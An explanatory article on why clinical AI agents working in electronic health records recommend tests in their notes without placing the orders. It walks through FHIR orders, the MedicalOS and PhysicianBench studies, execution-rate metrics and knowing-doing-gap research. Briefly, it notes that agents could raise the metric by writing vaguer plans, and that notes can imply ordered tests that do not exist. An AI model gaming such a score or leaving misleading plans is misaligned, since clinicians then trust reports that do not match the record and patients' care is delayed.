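# Why clinical AI agents recommend tests they do not order

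## How a clinical agent places an order

A clinical agent is a language model that works in a loop inside an electronic health record (EHR), the system where hospitals keep notes, results and orders. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. It can look up a patient's history, write a note or order a blood test. In simulations, these agents sometimes write that a patient needs a test and then never order it. In *MedicalOS*, Zhu and Wu (2025) reported this omission in a prototype they had built. In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of omission in newer models, which they tested on 100 tasks based on real, de-identified patient records.

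A clinical agent orders a test by producing a structured instruction that software can execute. Recommending a test only requires writing a sentence, so the agent can recommend a test without ordering it.

### Advising and acting

A chatbot that advises only produces text. If it suggests a blood test, a doctor reads the suggestion and, if they agree, enters the order. Older decision-support software also mostly produced warnings and recommendations (Dinc and Ardic, 2026, *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*). An agent can also act on the patient's record. Dinc and Ardic want a clinician to approve any high-impact action, and they describe current systems as mainly doing preparatory work, such as gathering information, while people make the final decisions.

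Agents also differ from ordinary automation. *AI Agents for Multimodal Oncology Diagnosis* (Yang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed pipeline as y = fₙ(…f₁(x)), which applies the same functions in the same order for every patient. An agent has a goal g and a running state sₜ, the information it has gathered so far. At each step it picks an action aₜ = π(g, sₜ, Aₜ) from the set Aₜ of tools it may use. In the systems discussed here, the rule π is the language model. So a pipeline with a built-in step for ordering a blood test orders it every time, while an agent orders it only if the model picks that action at some step.

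### The loop

Liu and colleagues deliberately kept their version of the loop simple, at about 300 lines of Python, so that differences in score would come from the models and not from the harness. The harness is the software that gives a model its tools, runs its tool calls and controls when it may stop.

At each turn, the harness sends the model the task, everything that has happened so far, and a description of 14 tools. Nine search the record for information such as diagnoses, laboratory results, and existing orders. Four create medication orders, orders for tests or referrals, appointments, and messages in the record. The last saves a text file, which is where the agent's notes go.

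The model can reason in text, and it can emit one or more tool calls. A tool call is a structured instruction, with a tool's name and values for its fields, that the harness carries out. The harness adds each response to the history and sends the whole history back. A typical task in the benchmark takes 27 tool calls. When a reply contains no tool call, the harness treats its text as the final answer and ends the run. (It also ends the run after 100 steps, or when the agent gets stuck repeating itself.)

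In this design, searches and reasoning leave the record unchanged, and only a create call adds an order. The run ends when the model replies without a tool call, regardless of what it wrote. If the model replies "she needs a lipase test" and attaches no call, the run ends without an order for the test.

### One order, from sentence to result

In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman has had pain in her upper abdomen since the previous evening. The agent searches her record and finds gallstones on an old ultrasound and no recent blood tests. Gallstones can cause pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas that makes it leak an enzyme called lipase into the blood. The agent writes "she needs a lipase test", but it has only produced text and has not yet ordered the test.

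To order the test, the model has to emit a tool call. With the fields that Liu and colleagues give their order tool, and invented values, it could look like this:

```
create_service_request(
  patient        = "1207",
  code_code      = "3040-3",
  code_display   = "Lipase, serum",
  priority       = "urgent",
  reason_display = "Acute upper abdominal pain"
)
```

The number 3040-3 comes from LOINC, a catalogue of codes for laboratory tests. The harness turns the call into an entry that the record system can store. Most modern systems exchange such entries in a common format, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which the standards organisation HL7 maintains. FHIR has a type of entry for each kind of thing in a record, and the type for a test order is the ServiceRequest. Slightly shortened, hers would read:

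```
{
  "resourceType": "ServiceRequest",
  "id": "8842",
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "priority": "urgent",
  "code": { "coding": [ { "code": "3040-3",
                          "display": "Lipase, serum" } ] },
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/1207" },
  "reasonCode": [ { "text": "Acute upper abdominal pain" } ]
}
```

HL7's *Resource ServiceRequest*, which defines this entry, requires only a status, an intent and a subject. The code that names the test is optional, although a laboratory could do little with an order that doesn't name a test. Each ServiceRequest covers a single procedure. If the agent writes one line in its note calling for lipase, a liver panel and an ultrasound, it has to create three entries to order them, and it can create two and miss the third.

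The intent field contains a version of the distinction between recommending and ordering. HL7's *RequestIntent* (2023) defines a "proposal" as a suggestion that authorizes nobody to act, a "plan" as an intention that authorizes nobody else to act, and an "order" as a request that does authorize action. An agent could therefore create a valid ServiceRequest for lipase, marked as a proposal, and the laboratory would have no authority to run the test.

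The harness submits the entry with an HTTP POST, the kind of message a browser sends when someone submits a web form. If the server accepts the entry, HL7 specifies that it replies with the status code "201 Created" and the new entry's address, which includes an identifier the server has just assigned, in this case 8842. If the server refuses the entry, it returns an error code, and the agent has attempted an order but not placed one. In Liu and colleagues' harness, the model receives the created entry as its acknowledgement.

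The acknowledgement of the order contains no lipase value. A laboratory still has to accept the request, run the test and issue a report that refers back to the order. Suppose the report arrives 50 minutes later, with a lipase of 940 units per litre against an upper limit of 60. The agent can find it only by searching the record again for that patient and test code, which it can do only if its loop is still running or something has restarted it. If the agent finished its note after two minutes and nothing restarts it, the result stays unread until a person opens it.

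In real hospitals, an order usually stays in draft until a clinician signs it, as HL7's *order-sign* describes. Epic, a large EHR vendor, publishes a list of the connections it offers to outside software. That list, *By Interface Type*, labels the ordinary way of creating a ServiceRequest "Unsigned Order". An agent using this connection would create a draft, and the 58-year-old's blood test would wait for a doctor's signature. Epic states that its public interfaces are a subset of what it offers, so other routes may exist. By contrast, the create tools in Liu and colleagues' benchmark write directly to a test server.

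### Five states of a test

By the end of this sequence the lipase test has passed through five states, and it helps to keep them apart.

| State | What it means | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needed | The patient's condition calls for the test, whether or not anyone has noticed | Upper abdominal pain in a woman with gallstones |
| Requested | The agent's own text calls for the test now | "She needs a lipase test" |
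| Ordered | The record system has accepted an order that authorizes the test | ServiceRequest 8842, active |
| Performed | The laboratory has run the test and reported it | A report with a lipase of 940 |
| Result used | The agent or a clinician has read the result and taken it into account | Pancreatitis becomes the leading diagnosis |

The process can fail at any of these steps, and the remedies differ. If the patient needs a lipase test and the agent never mentions it, the agent's clinical judgement has failed, and better medical knowledge might help. If the agent asks for lipase in its text but doesn't place the order, its judgement was sound and the failure was in ordering. If the order exists but nobody reads the report, the patient is hardly better off, and a check for missing orders would not detect the problem.

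FHIR tracks only the middle of this sequence. Under HL7's *RequestStatus*, a "draft" request is not yet ready for action, an "active" request is in force, and a "completed" request is one whose work has been fully performed. No status shows that someone has read the result. A test mentioned only in a note has no status at all, because it has no ServiceRequest.

### Why the note doesn't give it away

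Suppose the agent ends its work with this plan: "Suspected pancreatitis. Check lipase urgently, keep nil by mouth, reassess with results." It could have written the same words whether or not it had ordered the lipase test. A doctor who reads the note without opening the list of orders can't tell whether the test was ordered, and "reassess with results" suggests that results are on their way.

Liu and colleagues print a transcript in which something like this happened. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, was working on the case of a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands were producing too little cortisol. It made 44 tool calls and saved a detailed management plan that mentioned a referral to cardiology, but it never created the ServiceRequest for the referral. (It also got the type of adrenal disease wrong, which was the more dangerous mistake.) The software returned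 an "ok" for saving the file, which indicated to the model that the last major step of the task had succeeded.

Liu and colleagues describe the referral in the same transcript as urgent, but the passage of the plan that they print says to refer the patient to cardiology only if her blood pressure is still poorly controlled after four to six weeks. On that wording alone, some readers, including me, would hesitate to call this a missing order, since a doctor could reasonably wait and place the referral later. This is why the definition of a requested test includes the word "now".

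A missing order could leave the 58-year-old without a diagnosis for hours. The night team reads that lipase has been checked, assumes the laboratory is slow, and puts off the decision that depended on the result. Pancreatitis can get much worse in that time. The research evidence on harm is less direct. Yang and colleagues cite findings that link treatment delays to higher mortality in several cancers, and a missing test order can delay treatment. Those findings don't show how often this happens or how many patients it affects.

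### How the simulations handle tests

A simulation can't run new tests on a patient, so its designers have to decide what an agent gets when it asks for one. One approach is to hide existing results and release them on request. Zhu and Wu did this with 214 simulated patients built from medical exam questions. Each case had an average of about 2.5 examination findings and 2.5 test results, which the agent saw only if it explicitly asked for them.

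When the agent asked for something that wasn't in the file, Zhu and Wu's system looked for the closest match, so a request for an abdominal ultrasound could return the report of an ordinary abdominal examination. If nothing came close, the system skipped the test, as it did for 87 of 415 examinations, about one in five.

An unavailable result is weak evidence that the test was a bad choice. In a simulation built on a real past case, the file contains only the results of tests the original doctors ordered. If they had sent the 58-year-old straight to a CT scan and never measured her lipase, an agent that asked for lipase would get nothing back, even if the request was reasonable. Substitution can instead give the agent credit for information that the test it requested would never have produced.

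Liu and colleagues instead had their agents search a real patient's de-identified record as it stood on a given date. A search for a test that nobody had done returns no entries. In the adrenal case, the agent looked for a level of ACTH, the hormone that drives the adrenal glands, and found none, though it could have ordered one. After each run, grading scripts query the server for entries that the agent created, so they can verify an order. But the paper describes no mechanism for returning the results of new orders.

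Each design therefore covers different stages of the lipase test. In Zhu and Wu's simulation, a successful request returns the finding immediately, so they can see whether the result improves the diagnosis, but ordering and performing the test are a single step. Liu and colleagues can check that a properly formed order exists, but their design stops before any laboratory handles a sample.

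## The MedicalOS finding and how to measure the gap

Zhu and Wu report the gap briefly near the end of their results. They write that MedicalOS can identify that a patient needs another test but "does not always successfully follow through in ordering those tests", and that the discrepancy becomes more apparent as the number of examinations grows. They give no figure for the gap, but under the most likely reading of their counts, the system failed to order about 3% of the tests it requested, which is less than a reader might expect from their wording.

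### How MedicalOS works

MedicalOS gives a language model tools for managing folders of patient documents and requesting examinations. In each run, the model first plays a primary-care doctor and interviews a simulated patient. It then looks up key terms in Wikipedia and PubMed, writes a report, and rates its confidence in the diagnosis from 1 to 10. If the rating is 7 or lower, the model rereads its report, picks an examination, requests it, and revises the report with the result. It repeats these steps until the rating exceeds 7 or it has requested four extra examinations.

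Zhu and Wu don't name the language model they used. This makes the gap hard to interpret, since weak and strong models might fail to order the tests they recommend at very different rates.

The 214 cases come from AgentClinic, a simulated clinic first released in 2024. Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (*AgentClinic*, 2026) had GPT-4 sort each question from a set of US medical licensing exam questions into a template, with symptoms for the simulated patient, findings for a simulated laboratory and the diagnosis for the grader. They then checked every case by hand.

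Requesting tests did help. In Zhu and Wu's evaluation, the model's diagnosis score was 84.7% with only the interview, 85.0% when it could also consult reference sources, and 90.2% when it could request tests as well. The score is the average similarity between the predicted and correct diagnoses, not the share of patients diagnosed correctly. The model's confidence also rose, from 5.5 without tests to 7.2 with them, but some of that rise is built in because the loop keeps requesting tests until confidence passes 7.

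### Counting the missing orders

Zhu and Wu give the number of patients who needed each number of examinations. Multiplying out gives a total.

| Examinations per patient | Patients | Examinations in all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 26 | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 |
| 3 | 23 | 69 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 214 | 428 |

Elsewhere, Zhu and Wu report that the system ordered 415 examinations. Their chart shows both requested and ordered examinations, but in the text they give only this one set of counts, which they describe as examinations that patients "required". If the counts are requests, MedicalOS requested 428 tests and ordered 415, which is 13 (3.0%) fewer. If they are orders, they contradict the figure of 415, and the number of requests is unknown. The first reading is more plausible, but Zhu and Wu use the two terms loosely, calling the 87 unmatched examinations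 both "ordered" and "requests".

MedicalOS should write one report after the interview and another after each result. Zhu and Wu give the expected average as 2.53 reports per patient, which equals 1 + (415 − 87)/214. The 415 therefore includes the 87 examinations that returned nothing, so the 13 missing orders can't simply be tests that the case files lacked.

The harness may have caused some of the 13, though. Three patients appear with five examinations, although the limit was four. If the model requested a fifth examination and the software blocked it, those three requests would count as missing orders even though the model could not place them. The jump from 23 patients with three examinations to 50 with four also suggests that the limit cut many work-ups short.

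The claim that the gap widens in longer work-ups is hard to assess because Zhu and Wu's text doesn't report the shortfall by length. If all 13 missing orders fell on the 76 patients with three or more examinations, who account for 284 examinations, the shortfall among them would be 4.6%. With numbers this small, a few unlucky runs could produce the pattern. Longer work-ups also offer more chances to lose an order, even if the risk per test stays the same.

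MedicalOS left out other things at a similar rate. Zhu and Wu instructed it to recommend three drugs for each patient at discharge. It recommended three for 202 patients, two for nine, one for one, and none for two, which makes 625 of an intended 642, a shortfall of 2.6%. Recommending a drug takes only text. If the system omitted written items about as often as test orders, the 13 missing orders might reflect general unreliability and have little to do with moving from text to action. (Some patients may have had only two suitable drugs, so the comparison is rough.)

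Zhu and Wu also compare the tests ordered with those in the dataset. They count 135 laboratory tests ordered against 105 "actual" ones, 80 imaging studies against 70, and 88 physical examinations against 80. This comparison differs from the gap between tests recommended and tests ordered because the system did place these orders. The differences total 48 and probably come from the 87 examinations with no match in the file, so they reflect the contents of the simulation.

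The study is decent evidence that a clinical agent can request a test and not order it, but poor evidence of how often that happens, because it covers only one prototype. Zhu and Wu also didn't test the cause, and their totals can't distinguish between the model losing track of the request, a malformed tool call and a limit in the software. They counted a request as ordered even when the simulation substituted a different examination, which hides some failures.

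### An execution rate

A better measurement starts from individual tests. For one patient's encounter, let R be the set of requested tests and O the set of placed orders. Then:

```
execution rate      =  |R ∩ O| / |R|
unrequested orders  =  |O \ R|
complete encounter  :  R ⊆ O
```

The execution rate is the share of requested tests that the agent ordered. An unrequested order is one that matches nothing in the agent's text. An encounter is complete if the agent ordered every requested test.

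Suppose the agent treating the 58-year-old with abdominal pain requests five tests in its text: lipase, a liver panel, a blood count, calcium and an abdominal ultrasound. The record contains orders for lipase, the liver panel, the blood count and a chest X-ray. Three of the five requested tests were ordered, so the execution rate is 60%. The chest X-ray counts as one unrequested order, and the encounter is incomplete because the calcium and the ultrasound are missing.

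Two of her five requested orders are missing, but subtracting her four orders from her five requests gives only one, because one of the four was not requested. Subtraction could also undercount the missing orders in MedicalOS. Even if 428 is the number of requests, 13 is only the minimum number of missing orders, and each unrequested order among the 415 would add one more.

The reported figure also depends on how a study combines patients. Suppose a second patient needs only a urine test, and the agent requests and orders it. Pooled over both patients, the execution rate is four out of six, or 67%. The average of the two patients' rates is 80%, and half the encounters are complete. A study should state which measure it uses, because the pooled rate gives more weight to long work-ups. Where the agent requests nothing, as for the 26 patients without examinations in MedicalOS, the rate is undefined,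 and scoring those patients as 100% would overstate the system's performance.

The execution rate doesn't measure clinical judgement, because it leaves out any needed test that the agent never requested. An agent could also improve its rate by requesting fewer tests. And an unrequested order isn't necessarily a mistake, since the agent may have had a good reason for the chest X-ray and not written it down. A doctor would have to look at the case to judge whether the order was appropriate.

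### Checking the call or the record

To determine O, a study has to check which orders exist. Some benchmarks don't check this and instead score the action the agent tried to take.

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) contains 300 tasks based on the records of 100 patients. In one type of task, the agent looks up a patient's last HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and orders a new test if the result is more than a year old. The agent searches a working FHIR server, but the harness never sends its orders there. It checks only that each order is valid JSON, the data format used for orders, and returns a success message. Grading rules then check the order's contents. Jiang and colleagues chose this design because the server takes about 90 seconds to start, and real orders would have required resetting it for every task.

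This method can detect an agent that never attempts an order, but it can't show whether the record system would have accepted an attempted order. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,000 runs of two small open models on MedAgentBench. The agents emitted 189 orders for tests and referrals, but the server held none of them afterwards. Under the definition used here, the agents placed no orders, whatever their benchmark score.

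On MedAgentBench, some models had more trouble with actions than with searches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, the best of the 12 models that Jiang and colleagues tested, succeeded on 85% of tasks that only required looking something up and 54% of those that could require changing the record. But three of the 12 models did better on the second kind. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, succeeded on 53% of the lookup tasks and 71% of the others. These are old models, and the tools mattered a lot. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that GPT-4.1 reached 91% on a second version of the benchmark, which has a new prompt and tools that spare the agent from writing raw server requests.

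Neither score is an execution rate, because in MedAgentBench the user tells the agent what to order, often with the exact code. A missing order, by contrast, follows a recommendation the agent made itself. An agent could follow instructions very well and still fail to act on its own recommendations.

Other benchmarks inspect the record after the run. Liu and colleagues do this with real ServiceRequests on a test server. According to *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), FHIR-AgentEval checks both the agent's replies and the server's state after appointment and genetic-testing tasks. Outside medicine, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses a stricter check, in which software compares the final database with a target state after each of 507 business tasks. This also catches changes nobody asked for, such as a duplicate support ticket, which is the business equivalent of an unrequested order.

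A single target state fits medicine poorly, because doctors can reasonably work up the same patient in different ways. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026) proposes that benchmarks define acceptable ranges of practice, drawn from expert consensus, guidelines and observed care. They would score whether each action suits that point in the work-up and whether the agent avoids unsafe steps, unsafe omissions, and wasted tests and money. For the 58-year-old, such a benchmark might accept an ultrasound before or after the lipase result but penalise an agent that never checked lipase.

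The benchmark proposed by Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues and the execution rate measure different things. An agent that recommends five pointless scans and orders them all has an execution rate of 100%, but it would lose marks for waste on the benchmark. When a necessary order is missing, evaluators need the agent's text to tell whether it failed to recognise that the test was needed or recommended the test without ordering it. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also warn that agents may learn to raise a score without improving care. The execution rate is easy to raise this way, because an agent could do it by writing vaguer plans.

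A single run per patient may not be enough, either, because the execution rate could change noticeably on the next run. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each of 50 tasks five times with identical inputs. With Llama-3.1-8B at a fairly random setting, 43 tasks produced an order in at least one run, but 26 of those also had a run with no order. At a nearly deterministic setting, this happened in one of 21 tasks. Ordering nothing was the right answer in some tasks, so not every run without an order missed one. The models were also small and compressed, and larger ones might well be more consistent.

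### Matching requests with orders

R is harder to fill in than O, because someone has to read the agent's text and decide what it requests. *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on a similar problem, extracting orders from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. On 100 conversations containing 255 orders, the best system, which used GPT-4, scored 81.8% on a measure that penalises both omitted and invented orders. Medically trained annotators didn't fully agree with each other (agreement was 0.768).

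An agent's note is tidier than a conversation, and newer models would probably make fewer extraction errors. But if the true shortfall is around 3%, an extraction method with errors close to that size can't measure it. For now, a careful study would have people read the notes, or at least a large sample of them.

Some requests are too vague to count toward R. Zhu and Wu reproduce a MedicalOS report on a patient with fever and a cough after gallbladder surgery. The report's plan includes "additional diagnostics". A doctor would expect some test to follow, but the phrase doesn't specify which.

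Synonyms also complicate the measurement. "Serum lipase" and "pancreatic lipase level" are the same request, but a program that compares strings would count one missing order and one unrequested order. In *Seeing Is Not Acting*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare agents' clinical statements with doctors' reference answers in stages. They look for identical wording, then for listed aliases, and then use a language model to judge whether the remaining phrases mean the same thing. Finally, they pair each item with at most one other. In calibration, their main judge model agreed with clinicians' labels 86.5% of the time. That may be accurate enough to compare models whose scores differ widely, but it's too inaccurate to measure a gap of a few percent unless exact matches and aliases settle nearly all the pairs.

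(Despite the title, Ding and colleagues' main result concerns a different gap. Across 12 models, the median score was 48% for recognising the relevant evidence and 12% for naming the right next actions. Both scores come from written answers. A model that reads the evidence and names the wrong action has failed before there is any correct request to execute.)

Codes help with synonyms, but someone still has to decide which parts of an order to compare. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' reruns, some orders had the same referral code but different labels, "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and "Orthopedic surgery referral". They treated these as the same order. If they had also compared the labels, the number of tasks with clinically different orders would have risen from 0 to 10 out of 21 for Llama at the nearly deterministic setting.

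One-to-one matching doesn't work for test panels. A liver panel normally includes bilirubin, so an agent that requests bilirubin and orders a liver panel will get the result it requested, yet strict matching would record a missing order and an unrequested one. A more sensible rule is to count a request as executed if some placed order would produce the requested result. One order can then satisfy several requests, but an agent that requests a liver panel and orders only bilirubin hasn't executed its request. Under this rule, MedicalOS would get no credit for an abdominal ultrasound when the file returned a physical examination.

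Conditional advice such as "CT if the pain persists" stays out of R because the patient doesn't need the CT now. If the agent later notes that the pain has persisted, the CT belongs in R. If the run ends first, a study should list the CT separately, since it still depends on someone checking on the patient.

Whether to count delayed tests is more a matter of convention. In one of Corbeil and colleagues' examples, a doctor wants an HbA1c "in a month or so", and the annotation counts it as an order. Here it would not count as a requested test, because the patient doesn't need it now. Either choice is defensible, but two studies that choose differently will report different rates for the same notes. In the same example, the annotation leaves out omeprazole, which the patient was already taking, because continuing it requires no new order.

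A study should likewise count an existing order as satisfying the agent's request for a test. If another doctor ordered lipase an hour ago, the agent shouldn't order it again. Nor should a study count a test as missing when the agent had good reason to drop it. For example, the 58-year-old's agent might ask for a CT, then remove it from the plan after seeing an ultrasound that explains her pain.

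### What simulated patients distort

Simulated patients add errors that no matching rule can fix. Many clinical benchmarks use records written after the diagnosis was known, and Zhu, Li and Mao (2026; a different Zhu) measured how much such records raise models' accuracy in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* Four language models chose diagnoses from a list of 50 categories for 27,489 emergency admissions to one US hospital. They were right in 25% of cases with information recorded at arrival, 40% with a summary of the kind benchmarks use, and 45% with the history from the discharge summary.

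Deleting the names of diagnoses left the gap unchanged. In an example invented by Zhu and colleagues, the arrival record mentions only weakness, while the later summary mentions black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen. The summary never names gastrointestinal bleeding, but any doctor would think of it. Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, because the patient might have mentioned the stools on arrival and the database has no doctor's notes from then.

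They also examined simulators that invent results for tests nobody performed. Telling the simulator the diagnosis changed how strongly its laboratory results pointed to that diagnosis by at most 1.4 percentage points. The type of simulator mattered more. General-purpose models prompted to make up results kept only 16–32% of the diagnostic information in real results by one measure, and 43–62% by another. A model trained on real records kept 72–76%.

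The prompted models also made patients more typical. When a patient's real result was normal but the disease usually causes an abnormal one, one of these simulators changed it to abnormal 61% of the time. Such a simulator could give a high lipase to a patient with pancreatitis whose real lipase was normal. An agent might then settle on the diagnosis early and never request the CT that a real doctor would have needed, so the study would lose a chance to see whether the agent orders a CT when one is needed.

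It's unclear how much this affects missing orders. Zhu and colleagues had six agents diagnose the same patients from different versions of the text. The benchmark-style summary raised their accuracy by 7 points on average, but the agents requested about six examinations per patient with either the summary or the arrival record. This is some evidence that hindsight in the text inflates accuracy without shortening the work-up much. An execution rate also compares an agent's requests with its own orders, so a leaked diagnosis should distort the rate less than it distorts accuracy.

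Limits on run length are probably a bigger concern. When Schmidgall and colleagues cut the number of exchanges allowed in AgentClinic from 20 to 10, diagnostic accuracy fell from 52% to 25%. Such a limit can also create missing orders if it stops an agent between writing a request and placing the order. A study should therefore record why each run ended, and report requests left open when the software stopped the agent separately from those left open when the agent chose to finish.

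## Decisions that stay in the written text

In the simplest kind of missing order, the agent reaches the right decision and writes it in the note, but finishes without making the tool call that would enter it in the record, even though no limit cut the run short and no server refused a request. Liu and colleagues call this an output gap. The term also covers prescriptions and referrals, but it applies only when the action is correct, so a pointless scan that the agent recommends and doesn't order is a missing order but not an output gap.

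The PhysicianBench benchmark is the best evidence that capable models still recommend tests they do not order, though it doesn't show how often. The cause is unsettled. The model may have trouble acting on what it has worked out, it may make too few tool calls of every kind, or it may leave the ordering to a doctor. Researchers have found signs of each, but mostly in experiments where the model had nothing to order.

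### What PhysicianBench measured

Liu and colleagues built their 100 tasks from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary-care doctor sends a specialist a question, and the specialist reads the patient's record and replies in writing. The tasks cover 21 specialties, and a panel of 11 physicians reviewed them. Each task has several checkpoints (670 across all tasks), and an agent must pass every checkpoint in a task to complete it.

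The checkpoints test whether the agent found the necessary data, reasoned correctly about it, created the right entries in the record and wrote a sound note. For an action checkpoint, a script searches the server for an entry such as a CT angiogram order or a statin prescription in the right dose range. A language model grades the notes and much of the reasoning against a rubric. The same decision can therefore pass in the note and fail in the record, so the benchmark can detect an output gap.

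GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, completed 46.3% of the tasks, the most of the 12 models. The table gives results for seven of the models. The last two columns show the share of each model's failed checkpoints that concerned actions and the share that concerned reasoning.

| Model | Tasks completed | Tool calls per task | Action share of failures | Reasoning share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
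| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 41.9 | 19.4% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 25.2 | 17.4% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 16.2 | 14.3% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 39.8 | 20.6% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 35.3 | 15.3% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 13.7% | 28.0 | 19.3% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 30.4 | 19.7% | 50.1% |

Actions made up an average of 18.8% of failed checkpoints across all 12 models, ranging from 14.3% to 20.6%. Liu and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that models have difficulty turning decisions into entries, largely regardless of their capability.

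That doesn't follow, because a share of failures isn't a failure rate. Suppose 150 (an invented number) of the 670 checkpoints concern actions. If a weak model fails 400 checkpoints and 19% of those failures concern actions, it has failed 76 of the 150 action checkpoints, or about half. If a stronger model fails only 200 checkpoints with the same 19% share, it has failed 38 action checkpoints, or about a quarter, which is half the weak model's rate.

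Something like this seems to have happened with the two models that Liu and colleagues examined most closely. Action failures made up a larger share of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints (19.4%) than of Claude Opus 4.6's (17.4%), but GPT-5.5 had fewer failures of every type, including output gaps. The output gap was the main kind of action failure in both models, so it accounts for at most those shares of their failed checkpoints.

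Reasoning errors are a bigger problem, accounting for about half of all failures. In the same two models, these were mostly omissions, such as a missing dose, monitoring plan or safety warning, and the agent rarely reached a plainly wrong conclusion. Because one failed checkpoint fails the whole task, closing the output gap would complete only the tasks that had no other errors.

Newer models may do better. GPT-5.5 still led Liu and colleagues' public leaderboard in June 2026, but stronger models have come out since. *KlinikeBench* (2026), a different clinical benchmark with 333 tasks, reports that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra both score higher than GPT-5.5 on all four measures, by half a point to 14 points. Since the tasks are different, these scores can't be compared with the 46.3%, and they don't show whether newer models still leave output gaps on PhysicianBench.

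### Trouble acting on a decision

Researchers outside medicine use the term "knowing-doing gap" for cases where a model works out the right thing to do and then does something else. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured it in a simple game. The model faces a row of buttons, each of which gives a random reward around an average the model doesn't know. It gets 50 presses to collect as much as it can. If it sticks with the best button so far, it may miss a better one it has never tried.

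A standard solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which gives every button a score and presses the one with the highest. In its usual form, the score is:

```
score(a) = average reward from a + c * sqrt( ln(t) / n(a) )
```

Here t is the number of presses so far, n(a) is the number of presses on button a, and c sets how much weight exploring gets. The second term is large for a button with few presses and infinite for an untried one, so the algorithm tries every button before it settles.

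Schmied and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, write out this algorithm, compute the scores and then act on them. Over 64 games, its calculations pointed to the right button 87% of the time. But when the calculation was right, the model pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58%, it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts this second figure at 64%.)

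Gemma always pressed a button, but it favoured familiar ones even when its text contained the right decision. That mismatch resembles an output gap. When Schmied and colleagues had Gemma try every button once at the start, it performed almost as well as the algorithm, which suggests that it could act on its information well enough once it no longer had to explore. A clinical agent that writes "check lipase" and finishes has a different problem, because it hasn't chosen a more familiar test over lipase.

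Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, come closer to the clinical case because they study tool calls. They gave 18 models 1,076 tasks, each in two versions. In one, the model only had to name the tools that the task would require. In the other, it worked on the task freely, and the researchers recorded which tools it used. A model can thus be right or wrong in its judgement and, separately, right or wrong in its use of tools. Their directional gap compares the two kinds of mismatch:

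```
directional gap =  % of tasks with right judgement, wrong tool use
                 - % of tasks with wrong judgement, right tool use
```

A positive gap means the model names the right tools but fails to use them correctly more often than the reverse. A model can make mistakes and still have a gap near zero, because the two kinds of mismatch can cancel out and tasks where both judgement and tool use are wrong don't affect the gap.

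The standard version of Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, named the right tools but used them wrongly in 43.87% of the 310 tasks that always need a tool. It did the reverse in 1.29%, a gap of 42.58 percentage points. For the version that reasons before it answers, the figures were 4.31% and 2.35%, a gap of 1.96 points. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps mainly by turning correct judgements into tool calls.

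Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before it answers, and its gap on the same tasks was +44.51, slightly worse than that of the Qwen model without reasoning. The two Qwen versions may also differ in training, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the drop between them.

GPT-5.5's gap was +6.12 on the tasks that always need a tool but +55.98 on mixed tasks, where the model needs a tool for one part and can answer another from memory, such as giving today's weather in France's capital and naming the city. Li and colleagues interpret gaps like this as evidence that models find it easier to recognise the need for a tool than to make the call. But an unnecessary call also counts as wrong tool use. GPT-5.5 used exactly the right tools in only about 15% of the mixed tasks yet solved 85% of them, so in at least 70% it used the wrong set of tools and still got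 the right answer. It's hard to see how it could have done that so often without calling the tools it needed, so many of these errors were probably needless look-ups, such as checking the capital of France.

The tasks that always need a tool are a better guide to missing orders. On these tasks, GPT-5.5 named the right tools but then failed to use them correctly 9.35% of the time. That rate is substantial, but it includes wrong and superfluous calls as well as missing ones.

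Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to look inside the model. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, move through a maze drawn in text, where it had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. From the model's internal activity, they estimated where it took itself to be, and from its past moves, they estimated how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the value that a move gives up:

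```
belief-action gap =  expected value of the best move
                   - expected value of the move the model made
```

Both expected values use the model's estimated belief about its position. The gap is zero if the model makes the best move given that belief, even if the belief is wrong.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model move immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. That agrees with the Qwen result, but the measurement is not very reliable. The estimated values predicted only 29% of the model's new moves before reasoning and 45% after. Random guessing among four directions would be right 25% of the time, so the values used to calculate the first gap barely describe the model's behaviour.

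Okcu and colleagues describe three individual cases in which the model walked into a wall, even though it correctly answered that the way was blocked when they asked it separately about the same position. Three cases are too few to show how common this is.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning asserting that its second choice was the correct move. The model switched every time when it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed its choice in fewer than 10% of cases. In this maze, claims about a move in the reasoning text strongly affect the next action.

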